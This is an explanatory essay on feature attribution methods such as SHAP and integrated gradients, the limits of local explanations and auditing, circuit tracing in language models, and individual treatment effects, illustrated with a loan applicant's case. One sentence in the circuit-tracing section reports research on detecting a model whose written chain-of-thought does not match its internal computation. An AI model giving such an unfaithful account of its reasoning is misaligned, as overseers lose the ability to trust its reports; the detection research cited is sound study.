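The baseline is a comparison group with one member, such as a black picture for images or a row of zeros for text. Any feature that matches the baseline gets an attribution of zero, because the factor xᵢ − bᵢ is zero. With a black baseline, every black pixel in a photograph of a crow gets zero, even if the network recognises crows by their black feathers. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee in which changing the baseline from zeros to the average of the data could reverse the sign of most attributions.

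### Ana's second job

The first comparison group is people with neither a second job nor a mortgage, who all score 0.2. Adding Ana's second job first raises the score from 0.2 to 0.8, and adding her mortgage then lowers it to 0.4. Adding the mortgage first raises the score from 0.2 to 0.6, and adding the job then lowers it to 0.4. The job adds 0.6 in one order and subtracts 0.2 in the other, so its attribution, the average of the two changes, is +0.2. The mortgage subtracts 0.4 in one order and adds 0.4 in the other, so its attribution is 0.

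If the comparison group consists of people with only a mortgage, who score 0.6, Ana's mortgage doesn't change the score because they have one too. Her second job lowers the score from 0.6 to 0.4 whichever feature is added first, so its attribution is −0.2.

| Comparison group | Average score | Second job | Mortgage |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.2 | +0.2 | 0 |
| mortgage only | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0 |
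| second job only | 0.8 | 0 | −0.4 |
| both, like Ana | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| all four rows equally | 0.5 | 0 | −0.1 |

Merrick and Taly proved that the interventional attribution against a group is the average of the attributions against its members, one at a time. If a share q of the group has only a mortgage and everyone else has neither feature, Ana's second job therefore gets

0.2 × (1 − q) − 0.2 × q = 0.2 − 0.4q

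and her mortgage gets 0 throughout. With q at 30% the job gets +0.08, and with q at 70% it gets −0.08. Suppose the bank compares each applicant with last year's applicants who had no second job. It could tell Ana that her job helped her, and a year later tell somebody with exactly the same record that it hurt, only because more of the other applicants had mortgages.

Integrated gradients gives the same +0.2 and −0.2 if one extends the table to fractions of a job and a mortgage in the simplest way, with the formula

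score = 0.2 + 0.6 × job + 0.4 × mortgage − 0.8 × job × mortgage

On the line from "neither" to "both", the slope for the second job falls steadily from +0.6 to −0.2 at Ana's own record. The average slope is +0.2, but the credit comes from the early part of the line, among imaginary applicants with only a fraction of a mortgage.

Without the second job, Ana would score 0.6 and get the loan. Yet when the bank compares her with people who have neither a second job nor a mortgage, her second job gets an attribution of +0.2. That figure is calculated correctly, but it averages the effect of a second job for somebody without a mortgage and for somebody with one. Ana has a mortgage, so only the second effect, −0.2, applies to her. White and d'Avila Garcez (2021) warn in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* that KernelSHAP's numbers do not directly give the effect of changing a feature.

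White and d'Avila Garcez think that a satisfactory explanation should include an equation linking the prediction to the features, at least near the instance. In Ana's case, the equation would show that the combination of job and mortgage lowers the model's output by 0.8. SHAP splits this reduction equally between the two features, which leaves 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 for the job and 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 for the mortgage. Because it gives only one number per feature, it can't show the effect of the combination separately.

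### Why the narrowest class explains nothing

Reichenbach's advice to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics fails for attributions if it means comparing Ana only with people like herself. If everyone in the comparison group has a second job and a mortgage, as she does, the blanks on the form are always filled with her own entries, so the score stays at 0.4 and every attribution is zero. Integrated gradients also gives zero everywhere if the baseline is the instance itself, and LIME cannot fit a slope to identical copies.

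Each feature used to narrow the comparison group drops out of the explanation. Watson points out that an applicant who wants to be compared only with people of similar age and income effectively sets the attributions of age and income to zero. This is fine if she has no interest in those features, but it also lets institutions hide a feature's effect. Suppose a model deducts 0.3 from every woman's score. A bank that compares women only with other women will report that sex contributed nothing.

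A comparison group can have much the same effect even if nobody matched it to the individual on purpose. In another of Merrick and Taly's removal firm examples, the model gives a 1 only to men who lift well. Both conditions are equally necessary, but KernelSHAP's version gives 0.45 to lifting and only 0.05 to being a man. Nine in ten of the comparison applicants are men, so the applicant being explained, a man who lifts well, rarely differs from them in sex. In a third example, Merrick and Taly explained why a model gave a well-educated person a low chance of earning more than $50,000 a year. About 55% of the people in the comparison data were so similar to this person that comparisons with them gave every feature an average attribution within 0.02 of zero.

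Members of the class that the 40% is based on should therefore resemble Ana in everything that affects repayment, while an attribution's comparison group has to differ from her in the features that the bank wants to explain.

### A fact about Ana or a fact about other people

Since q describes other applicants, one may suspect that an attribution really describes a population. Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) make this complaint about SHAP in *VARSHAP*. They simulated three groups of patients, A, B and C, whose outcome depended on two measurements. In one dataset, all three groups followed the same formula, while in another, group C followed a different one. For a patient in the middle of group A, the model behaved the same in both cases, but SHAP's attribution for one measurement changed from positive to negative. The sign also changed when they replaced the trained networks with the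 exact formulas, so training errors did not cause it. Gajewski and colleagues call this an inherent flaw and conclude that SHAP may miss the local factors behind a prediction.

The usual defence is that attributions are contrastive: they explain why one thing happened rather than another, so the explanation should change when the alternative does. White and d'Avila Garcez cite a review by Miller of more than 250 works, mainly in philosophy and psychology, which found that people's explanations typically take this form. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) interprets Shapley values as answers to the question "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?", where E(f(x)) is the average score. On this reading, the SHAP values for the patient in group A should have changed, because the average patient had changed.

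An attribution that depends on a comparison group still seems to be about the individual case. Whether a child is tall for her class depends on the other children, but it is still a fact about her. Similarly, "Compared with applicants who have only a mortgage, Ana's second job lowered her score by 0.2" is true, and it is about Ana. But she cannot leave out the comparison group, because the 0.2 is measured relative to it.

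A comparison group differs from a reference class. In the reference class problem, which *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024) states formally, different classes give conflicting answers to the same question. The attributions of +0.2 and −0.2 answer different questions, so the same report can include both. The first helps explain why Ana scored higher than somebody with neither feature, and the second helps explain why she scored lower than somebody with only a mortgage.

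Naming the group is not always enough, because a group's average may not match any of its members. In the evenly spread group, the average score is 0.5, but no applicant gets that score, so Ana has no average applicant to compare herself with. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* discusses this problem in general terms.

Averaging over a comparison group can also cancel out differences. If half the group has only a mortgage and half has neither feature, the average score is 0.4, the same as Ana's. There is then no difference from the average to explain, and both of her attributions are zero. Yet her second job changes the score by 0.2, up or down, in the comparison with each member of the group.

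Merrick and Taly found such cancellation in real data. For the well-educated person with the low predicted income, education had an average attribution of −0.01, which suggests it hardly mattered. When they sorted the comparison cases into clusters that gave similar attributions, education's attribution was +0.08 against 28% of the cases, −0.15 against 10% and −0.47 against 2%. In a model of hourly bicycle hire, the time of day contributed an average of 3 rentals to a prediction of 210, but it was the most important feature in more than 60% of individual comparisons.

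They recommend checking how much the individual attributions vary before relying on the average, and reporting clusters where they vary widely. They also recommend stating the sampling error, since programs often use only a small sample of the comparison group. With 100 randomly chosen comparison cases, the estimated attribution for the time of day was −10 rentals, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15. Two analysts using the same group could therefore get opposite signs if they drew different samples.

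### Choosing the group to fit the question

It makes sense to choose the comparison group according to the question being asked. A student who gets a B+ usually wants to know what separated her work from an A−, so Merrick and Taly would compare it with the A− papers rather than with all the papers. They say that the person who receives the explanation should consciously choose the comparison.

Ana wants to know why the bank refused her, so the natural comparison is with applicants it approved. These have either a second job or a mortgage, but not both. If the two kinds are equally common, the attribution is −0.1 for her second job and −0.2 for her mortgage, which add up to the gap between the approved applicants' average score of 0.7 and her 0.4. Neither feature now appears to have helped her, and removing either one from her record would indeed raise her score. The puzzling +0.2 came from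 comparing her with people the bank would also have refused. It explains why she scored higher than they did, but refused applicants usually want to know why they were refused.

Each approved row is also one of Ana's two counterfactual explanations. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) proves that if the bank compares Ana with a single counterfactual, every feature that has the same value in both gets an attribution of zero. An attribution against approved applicants is therefore close to a summary of the ways Ana could have been approved.

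Merrick and Taly compared one borrower with two different groups, using data from Lending Club, a US lending company. Their model gave the borrower, who had a high income, a default risk of 0.28, which led to rejection under a cut-off that accepted only 15% of applications. Against all applicants, the number of recently opened accounts received an attribution of 0.10, while credit score, income and the ratio of debt to income each received 0.00. Against accepted applicants, recent accounts received 0.11 and the other three features received 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. Recent accounts remained the main reason, but the other three features now made up almost a third of the gap between the borrower's risk and the group's average.

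Even when Ana is compared only with approved applicants, her explanation depends on who happened to apply. It will be mainly about her second job if most of the approved applicants have only a mortgage, and mainly about her mortgage if most have only a second job.

Watson goes further and lets the comparison depend on the aims and beliefs of the person who asks. He holds that no single explanation is correct for everyone, but that some are better than others. In one example, Bert and Ernie have identical medical records, and a model predicts that their diabetes will progress badly. Bert refuses to eat fewer carbohydrates, and Ernie refuses to eat less fat. Watson chooses a different comparison group for each patient, so that the explanation points towards a diet that patient would accept. Bert's body mass index gets an attribution of 95 and his blood pressure 29, while Ernie's get 43 and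 67.

This is a strange account of why the model gave the two men their scores, though it may be good advice for both. The model treated Bert and Ernie identically, and their explanations differ only because of their tastes in food, which are not in the data. Each set of numbers is accurate for its comparison group, but if Bert and Ernie compared explanations without knowing about the groups, they would reasonably conclude that one of them had been misinformed.

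Watson's rule is also open to question. He chooses the comparison group that leads to the highest expected reward for the person asking. His example is a 21-year-old Black defendant who is deciding whether to sue the makers of COMPAS, a risk-scoring program used in US courts, for racial bias. An imitation of COMPAS placed the defendant in the highest risk group. Watson compares high-risk defendants with 356 people aged 33 or under who had at least one earlier offence but below-average predicted risk. The gap between Black and white defendants' attributions for race is larger with this comparison group than with the whole dataset.

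That comparison is reasonable for an audit, because it holds age roughly fixed and can help show why similar people got lower scores. But Watson prefers it because it makes the defendant more confident that the program is biased, which raises the expected reward from suing. In his example, a lawsuit is worth 5 if the program is biased and −1 if it is not. Raising the defendant's belief in bias from 50% to 80% would raise the expected reward from 2 to 3.8, whether or not the program is biased. The rule is safe only if the defendant correctly allows for how Watson picked the group, and few defendants could do that.

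### More local attributions, and a checklist

Gajewski and colleagues try to do without a comparison group of people. Their method, VARSHAP, adds random noise to the instance's features and measures how widely the model's outputs scatter. It then holds one feature at its true value and records how much the scatter shrinks. The more it shrinks, the more that feature matters near this instance. VARSHAP keeps the Shapley formula but uses the variance of the output instead of the average score. In the simulation with the three groups of patients, VARSHAP's attributions changed much less than SHAP's when the distant group changed. Across tests on handwritten digits, wine quality and Parkinson's disease, its best versions had an average rank of 3.39, compared with 3.74 for KernelSHAP with sampled data and at least 5.5 for LIME.

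The population still affects VARSHAP's attributions, because the method scales the noise for each feature to that feature's variance in the training data. In a model that adds up weighted features, the size of an attribution is the squared weight times the variance of the noise. If the standard deviation of income in the training data were doubled, income would get four times the importance, even though the instance and the model were the same. The analyst also has to choose the overall amount of noise, which has much the same role as LIME's kernel width. The attributions always add up to minus the total variance of the model's output, so they shrink towards zero as the noise does. In a very small neighbourhood, only their relative sizes can be informative.

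VARSHAP also cannot show Ana whether a feature helped or hurt her, because variance ignores direction. If one adapts the method to yes/no entries by flipping each of hers with the same small probability, her mortgage comes out about four times as important as her second job. Removing them would change her score by 0.4 and 0.2, and the squares of those changes have the same four-to-one ratio. But the result would be the same if both features had raised her score by those amounts. Gajewski and colleagues also acknowledge that their noise varies each feature independently, which may misrepresent features that normally go together.

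Sarpong and Commey respond to the same problem by asking for disclosure. They regard dependence on a baseline as correct behaviour, and as a failure only when researchers leave the baseline unstated or present their result as the only possible one. Their proposed checklist has ten items, including the comparison group, the rule for filling in missing features, the sample size and the method's known weaknesses. In their example of a credit-risk model with 14 features, the comparison group is 1,000 records from the training data. Under weaknesses, they note that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, so the attributions may understate their joint effect.

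A bank that followed the checklist would have to state the comparison group when it told Ana that her second job "added 0.2". But the checklist is for authors and reviewers of studies, and it doesn't require them to choose a suitable group. Two banks with the same model could both complete all ten items and still report opposite effects for her second job. A bank that used applicants with neither a second job nor a mortgage would report +0.2, while one that used applicants with only a mortgage would report −0.2.

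## How much a local explanation reveals about the model

Suppose the bank names its comparison group, calculates Ana's attributions correctly and claims nothing about her finances. Its explanation then describes only what the model does with her record. Ana already knows that the model gave her 0.4. How much more does she learn about the model when the bank tells her that her second job counted for 0 and her mortgage for −0.1?

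### What an explanation rules out

Günther and colleagues judge how much a local explanation reveals by which models it rules out, in a 2025 paper that has also appeared as *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They start with all the models that the recipient considers possible, such as every decision tree with at most three levels of questions. The score rules out the models that would have scored the instance differently, and the explanation rules out those that would have come with a different explanation. An explanation that rules out no further models is trivial. "You scored 0.4 because you scored 0.4" is accurate but trivial, and a plausible story that a bank made up without looking at the model is trivial too.

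Ana's table is small enough to try this out. Assume she knows that the model has four rows and returns scores between 0 and 1, but has seen only her own score. The bank might approve or refuse each of the other three kinds of applicant, which gives eight possible patterns. Her attributions, calculated against the evenly spread group, tie the three unknown scores together. If people with only a mortgage score c, then people with only a second job must score c + 0.2, and people with neither must score 1.4 − 2c. Only four of the eight patterns are still possible, so Ana has learned a good deal. But the remaining models include both of these:

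| Applicant | The bank's model | Another possible model |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| second job only | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| mortgage only | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| both, like Ana | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Both models give Ana the same score and the same attributions. If she didn't have her second job, the first model would approve her loan, but the second model would lower her score to 0.3.

Eliminating a single model from an endless supply is not much of an achievement, so Günther and colleagues also ask whether the models that remain form a simpler set. They measure this with Rademacher complexity, which is a set's ability to fit random noise. One draws n people at random, flips a coin to label each of them +1 or −1, and looks for the function in the set whose outputs best match the labels. The complexity is the average quality of the best match:

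Rₙ(F) = E [ max over f in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

Here σᵢ is the coin flip for person i, and E is the average over all draws of people and coins. A set's complexity is high if it contains a function for every pattern of labels. Counting the approval patterns in Ana's table was a rough version of this test. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if the set of models that fit both the score and the explanation is strictly less complex than the set of models that fit the score.

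### Why one slope leaves a curve free

Most loan models use continuous quantities such as income. Suppose a bank tells an applicant how steeply the score rises with income at her income. If the model is a straight line, her score and this slope determine the whole line. If the model could be any differentiable function, meaning any curve without jumps or corners, they determine almost nothing, because the curve can bend up or down a fraction of a penny away from her income as long as it passes through her point at the right slope.

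The proof uses the same idea. For any sample of other applicants, consider the curve that best matches their coin flips. This applicant's income lies in a gap, perhaps a very small one, that contains nobody from the sample. We can redraw the curve inside the gap to give it the required slope without changing its value for anyone in the sample. The curves that share her explanation therefore fit the noise as well as the curves that share only her score.

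A model that looks simple overall can have the same problem. A ripple only 0.001 high can have a slope of 1 if it is short enough. If a nearly straight line has ripples like this, the slope at one point describes the ripple, and the applicant learns nothing about the line's overall slope.

Although SHAP uses scores from across the population, its values depend only on the average score and on the scores of records that share at least one entry with the instance. A decision tree of unlimited depth can put each person in the sample into a tiny compartment that contains none of those records, so it can fit any sequence of coin flips and still produce the required SHAP values. Günther and colleagues also found that, because the interventional version uses impossible records, a developer could change the model's scores for those records, and thereby the explanations, without changing any real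 person's score.

Their main results are as follows:

| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| slope at the instance | any differentiable function | slopes are limited and change at a limited rate |
| SHAP | a tree of any depth | the tree's depth is limited |
| anchor with some exceptions | a tree of any depth | the tree's depth is limited |
| anchor without exceptions | | it covers some share of the population |
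| counterfactual that is merely one approved record | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | the tree's depth is limited |
| nearest possible counterfactual | | always, in the classes they studied |

Anchors without exceptions and nearest counterfactuals reveal a lot about the model because they describe a whole region. Everyone who meets the anchor's conditions gets the same decision, and so does everyone who is closer to the instance than the nearest counterfactual. However, the programs people use to find counterfactuals search for a nearby record with a different decision but can't guarantee that it is the nearest.

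A developer could also make slopes informative by stating how far from the instance they stay roughly the same. Günther and colleagues proved that this works for all differentiable functions with limited slopes. They think recipients cannot deduce "any tangible information" from today's local explanations without this information or an assurance that the model is simple. They find it hard to imagine that such explanations would be adequate under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation.

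### Predicting the effect of a change

People often use attributions to judge what would happen if a feature changed. In a study of clinical trials, researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a trial's eligibility rules had no effect on its survival results. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives this as an example of an unreliable inference. Ana's second job, which has an attribution of zero, is a counterexample to that inference.

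A SHAP attribution can fail to show how a model behaves near an applicant, even when the model has only one feature. Suppose an applicant with an income of £30,000 scores 0.4, and that for incomes between £25,000 and £35,000 the score rises by 0.01 with every extra £1,000. With a single feature, the SHAP attribution is the applicant's score minus the comparison group's average score. If the model gives high scores to much richer people, so that the average is 0.5, income gets −0.1. If it gives them low scores and the average is 0.3, income gets +0.1. A small pay rise would raise this applicant's score by the same amount in both cases.

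Bilodeau and colleagues generalised this to every attribution method with two properties. The attributions must add up to the difference between the score and the comparison group's average, and when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, the method must treat each feature as if it were alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. For any such method, one can choose the model's behaviour near the instance and the feature's attribution independently, and some model will have both. The proof requires only that the comparison group includes some people outside the neighbourhood and that the type of model is flexible enough to change its behaviour between the instance and those people, as ordinary neural networks are.

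Therefore, no rule for inferring a model's local behaviour from an attribution can do better than random guessing in the worst case. Suppose a rule predicts whether raising a feature would increase or decrease the score. If it correctly classifies each decreasing model at least 90% of the time, there are increasing models that it correctly classifies at most 10% of the time. The slope, by contrast, always gives the correct direction if the change is small enough.

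This result concerns the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at typical cases. In a family of very simple formulas with one randomly chosen coefficient, the sign of the attribution was wrong at least a quarter of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, including credit approvals, wines and handwritten digits. For 20 examples from each dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions predicted which direction would raise the output and which features the output was most sensitive to. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than chance in almost every test. Slopes and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

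They advise deciding what one wants to know and then running the model on changed inputs until one has the answer. Ana's question about her second job takes only one run, but other questions can take many. In one of their examples, the question is whether a 5% change to any of ten features can change the output by more than 1%, in a model whose output never changes faster than its input. About 20,000 runs would catch more than 90% of such effects without any false alarms.

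### Checking explanations from outside

Unlike the bank, Ana can't run the model as often as she likes, but she and other applicants could pool their letters from the bank and check whether the explanations fit the decisions. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) calculated how many letters the applicants would need.

In this framework, an explanation consists of a region around the instance and a simple rule that should reproduce the model's decisions there. Anchors fit this description, and so do LIME and gradients when read as linear approximations. SHAP doesn't, because it is unclear what its region would be. An auditor receives a random sample of people with their decisions and explanations, and has to estimate how often the explanations are seriously wrong.

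To test Ana's rule, the auditor needs other people in her region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that the number of people an auditor needs is roughly proportional to one divided by the locality, which is the share of the population in the smallest region the method uses. If the regions are half as large, the auditor needs about twice as many people. Ana's anchor covers a quarter of applicants if they are evenly spread, so it would be easy to check.

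With more features, the regions can become extremely small. In one of Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's examples, the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. Around a point on the outer sphere, any straight-line rule either gets at least a sixth of its region wrong or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one person in a billion. They conclude that customers and campaign groups who see only decisions and explanations can never guarantee that a model is trustworthy, and that an auditor needs more access to the model itself. However, they think anchors can be checked on tables with few features.

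Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) are more hopeful in *XAudit*, but they give the auditor an easier job. Their auditor chooses which records to submit, knows the model's type and gets honest answers. The auditor only has to find out whether the model uses a particular feature, such as sex.

An auditor needs only one nearest counterfactual to find out whether a linear model uses a given feature. The shortest way across a straight boundary is at right angles to it, so the step from the instance to the counterfactual changes each feature in proportion to its weight. If the step leaves the feature unchanged, the model doesn't use it. Anchors may not help in the worst case, but on census data about incomes, typical anchors let the auditor estimate the weights with less than half as many queries as without them. For decision trees, the explanation was the path of questions that led to the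 decision. With these explanations, the auditor needed an average of 10 queries to discover that a tree with 1,158 nodes used gender, compared with 160 when testing random pairs of records. In a credit-default tree of similar size, the averages were 54 and 905.

These findings are compatible with the negative ones. Yadav and colleagues' auditor knows that the model belongs to a simple class. In the linear case, the auditor also gets the nearest counterfactual, which is informative by Günther and colleagues' test too. The savings also depend on the auditor trusting the bank's explanations. Yadav and colleagues point out that verifying an anchor can take more queries than testing the feature directly, so an auditor who suspects the bank of lying would do better to ignore its anchors. If the bank answered every query with a different model from the one it uses for decisions, the auditor could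 not tell.

### The same decision with different explanations

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana B, 2026) compares the explanations of different models that reached the same decision about the same person. Thackshanaramana B trained four kinds of tree-based model and a logistic regression, which is a linear model, on each of 24 datasets from areas such as medicine, credit and criminal justice. He or she kept the test cases that all five models classified alike, about 68% on average, and compared the SHAP feature rankings for every pair of models. In 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

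Much of the disagreement was between types of model. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based and a linear one. In the census income data, a tree-based model's most important features were typically marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression's were education, sex and age. Someone checking for sex discrimination would have suspected only the logistic regression. The explanations differ because a linear model can't represent interactions like the one between Ana's job and her mortgage, so it has to spread their effect over separate features.

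The headline figure probably overstates the problem somewhat. "Identical predictions" in this study means the same yes-or-no label, so one model may have scored a person 0.51 and the other 0.99, and SHAP values will often differ when the scores are that far apart. Thackshanaramana B regards a smaller experiment as the central result. With the same training data, the explanations for logistic regression and the tree-based program XGBoost had an average correlation of only 0.37, while those for pairs of XGBoost models trained with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1. But XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling, so the different seeds may have produced the same model. Neural networks, whose training does depend on chance, disagreed with each other in 34% of comparisons. The gap between pairs of different model types and pairs of the same type was also less than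 a third as large with LIME as with SHAP.

Each of these explanations may correctly describe its own model, even though they disagree. The results suggest that attributions carry some information about the model, since they probably wouldn't differ so regularly between trees and linear models otherwise. The study undermines the idea that the explanation would have been the same whichever accurate model the bank had chosen.

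Thackshanaramana B suggests measuring how well a person's explanations agree across several models before giving her any of them. A fifth model agreed with four others 89% of the time when the average correlation among the four was above 0.7, and 34% of the time when it was below 0.5. The thresholds come from the same datasets as these results, so they may work less well elsewhere.

Explanations can also conflict when the model stays the same. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* shows that eight popular methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients, all approximate the model with a simpler function. They differ only in the neighbourhood where they approximate it and in how they measure the error, but these differences can be enough to produce conflicting explanations of Ana's case.

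### Are the tests too demanding?

One objection to the impossibility results is that trained models tend to be smoother than the ones in the proofs. Günther and colleagues themselves cite accurate image classifiers whose slopes change only slowly. The experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues partly support this objection. Slopes are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, yet they predicted the effects of moderate changes quite well for some of the networks trained on tabular data. SHAP, however, did poorly on ordinary trained networks in the same experiments, so the objection doesn't help the case for SHAP.

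Günther and colleagues prove that an explanation reduces the complexity of the set, but not by how much. If the model's slope never changes, the explanation reveals the whole model, and the faster the slope can change, the less the explanation reveals. The researchers don't know how smooth a model has to be for explanations to be useful in practice, so a bank that wants to rely on its model being smooth should measure how smooth it is around the instance.

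The other objection is that local explanations are supposed to be local, so an explanation can be true of one point without revealing anything about the rest of the model. Günther and colleagues reply that we can't judge the quality of an explanation in isolation from other explanations. They also note that every practical method examines the model at other points, so its output constrains what the model can do there.

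That is a good reason to test explanation methods this way, but it doesn't make an individual explanation worthless. Suppose an applicant learns that the model would have approved her if she had £5,000 more in savings and everything else were unchanged. By the test, this is uninformative if the model could be any continuous function, because fixing the decision for one more record doesn't stop the function from fitting noise everywhere else. But this record may be the only one she cares about, so "no tangible information" understates what she has learned. She would be mistaken only if she generalised from it to other records.

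A slope can be just as correct and still be useless to her, because it describes arbitrarily small changes, while a real pay rise might be £1,000. To use the slope, she has to know that it stays about the same over the whole £1,000, which is the information Günther and colleagues want developers to add.

### Looking inside the model

All these results treat a model as a function from inputs to outputs. If one program looks up Ana's score in a table and another computes it with a formula, they count as the same model if they give the same score for every input. An explanation based on a model's internal workings could distinguish the two programs, so the theorems do not limit what such an explanation can reveal about those workings.

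For language models, a prominent method of this kind is the attribution graph, which Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). It is a diagram of the steps a model took to reach its next word (or part of a word) for one prompt. Much of a language model's computation takes place in blocks of artificial neurons called multi-layer perceptrons, which are hard to interpret. The researchers train a substitute, the cross-layer transcoder, to imitate these blocks using many more units. Only a few units are active at any time, which makes them easier to interpret.

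For the prompt in question, the researchers then build a local replacement model. They put the transcoder in place of the original blocks and add a correction wherever its output differs from theirs. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each word draws on the words before it, along with some scaling factors. What remains is linear, so they can calculate how much an active unit s contributed to a later unit or output t:

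A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t)

Here a(s) is how active unit s is, and w(s → t) is how strongly it influences t. The graph links the words of the prompt to the candidate next words through the active units.

The replacement model always produces the same output as the original for this prompt, but only because the corrections absorb whatever the transcoder fails to capture, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains. The match is therefore no evidence that the graph shows the right steps, just as SHAP values add up to the score whether or not they help predict changes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) adds that the two models behave identically only on the given input, since the corrections are specific to it.

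A transcoder without corrections is a better test. According to the notes in Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, the largest one had the same most likely next word as the original model on 50% of prompts. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which released software for drawing the graphs, says that they "(partially) reveal" the steps a model took. Because the researchers freeze the attention patterns, a graph can't show why the model used some words of the prompt rather than others.

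The transcoder may also reach the right output through different steps from the original model's. Its units can write directly to every later layer, so it could do in one step what the original model does in several. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) cites a critique from the same year by Lange and colleagues, who state in its title that cross-layer transcoders have an incentive to learn unfaithful circuits. Researchers can check for this by suppressing a unit's contribution in the original model and seeing whether the output changes as the graph predicts. Unlike the guaranteed match, this check tests the graph against the model itself.

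Other researchers extended the method, and some of their results are encouraging. *DifFRACT* (2026) applied it to an image generator and replaced all 32 targeted blocks at once without corrections. Over 512 prompts, the images were similar in content and quality to the original model's, though not identical. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) uses the graphs to check whether a model's written reasoning matches its internal computation, though it describes the graphs as an approximation of that computation.

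A graph also depends on people's choices. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* keeps only the 7,500 most influential units, because larger graphs strain the computer's memory. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), human experts work out the final circuit from the graph. A graph also describes only one prompt, just as a slope describes a curve at one point. If somebody changes a word, the active units, attention patterns and corrections can all change, and researchers have to draw a new graph to find out whether the model still works the same way.

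## Average effects and effects on one individual

The bank can delete the second job from Ana's record, run its model again and compare the two scores, but nobody can make the same comparison for Ana's life. If she gives up the job, she will never find out how the same years would have gone had she kept it. Much of the work on this problem comes from medicine, where a doctor may want to know what a treatment does for one patient rather than for patients on average.

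### The missing outcome

Suppose a patient can take a drug or go without it, and will then either recover (1) or not (0). Y(1) stands for the patient's outcome with the drug and Y(0) for the outcome without it. Statisticians call these the patient's potential outcomes. The individual treatment effect, or ITE, is the difference between them:

ITE = Y(1) − Y(0)

The drug's effect on an individual patient is +1 if the patient recovers only with the drug, −1 if the patient recovers only without it, and 0 if the outcome is the same either way.

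Nobody can both take the drug and not take it, so one of the two outcomes is never observed. This is the fundamental problem of causal inference, for which *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) cites a 1986 paper by the statistician Paul Holland. Trying the other option later doesn't solve the problem, because by then the patient is older and may already have recovered.

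Averages are easier. A randomised trial gives the drug to patients picked by lot, so the treated and untreated groups are alike apart from chance differences, and the gap between their recovery rates estimates the average effect. Researchers can also calculate this gap for patients who share certain recorded features x, such as age and sex. The result is the conditional average treatment effect, or CATE:

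CATE(x) = E[ Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x ]

Here E is the average over everyone whose features X equal x. Those people form a reference class. The same patient can belong to several reference classes, and the average effect can differ between them. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* illustrates this with aspirin, which guidelines recommend for people at high risk of coronary heart disease but not for people at low risk. Three established scores estimate this risk from similar facts about the patient, but their developers used different datasets. For at least 60% of the people who might receive aspirin, the recommendation depended on which score the doctor used.

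Even if everyone agreed on the class and the trial were large enough to give exact figures, the conditional average treatment effect (CATE) would still leave much unknown about the individual people in that class.

### What a perfect trial leaves open

Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, consider patients of whom 49% recover with a treatment and 21% without it. The CATE is 0.49 − 0.21 = 0.28. It is tempting to conclude that the treatment helps 28% of patients and makes no difference to the rest. That may be true, but the same trial results could also come from a population in which the treatment harms one patient in five:

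| Type of patient | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| recovers only with treatment | 28% | 49% |
| recovers only without treatment | 0% | 21% |
| recovers either way | 21% | 0% |
| recovers neither way | 51% | 30% |
| **recovery rate with treatment** | 49% | 49% |
| **recovery rate without treatment** | 21% | 21% |

The trial shows only that the share who benefit exceeds the share who suffer harm by 28 percentage points. Nobody can benefit without recovering under treatment, so at most 49% benefit. The share harmed cannot be negative, so at least 28% benefit. If p is the recovery rate with treatment and q the rate without it, the general rule is

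max(0, p − q) ≤ share who benefit ≤ min(p, 1 − q)

The share harmed is then between 0 and 21%. Recruiting more patients would make the estimates of 49% and 21% more precise but would not narrow these ranges, because no patient contributes to both rates.

Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, show why a patient might care about more than a drug's average effect. In their example, 10% of patients die with the drug and 10% die without it. The drug may have no effect on anyone's survival, or it may save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. A policy maker who counts deaths might see no difference between the two cases. But suppose the drug also relieves pain. If it has no effect on survival, anyone in pain would want it, but if it kills one patient in ten, people with mild pain would rather go without.

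A patient who took the treatment and recovered may ask whether the treatment was the reason. The probability of necessity addresses this question. It is the probability that such a patient would not have recovered without the treatment:

PN = P( Y(0) = 0 | treated, Y(1) = 1 )

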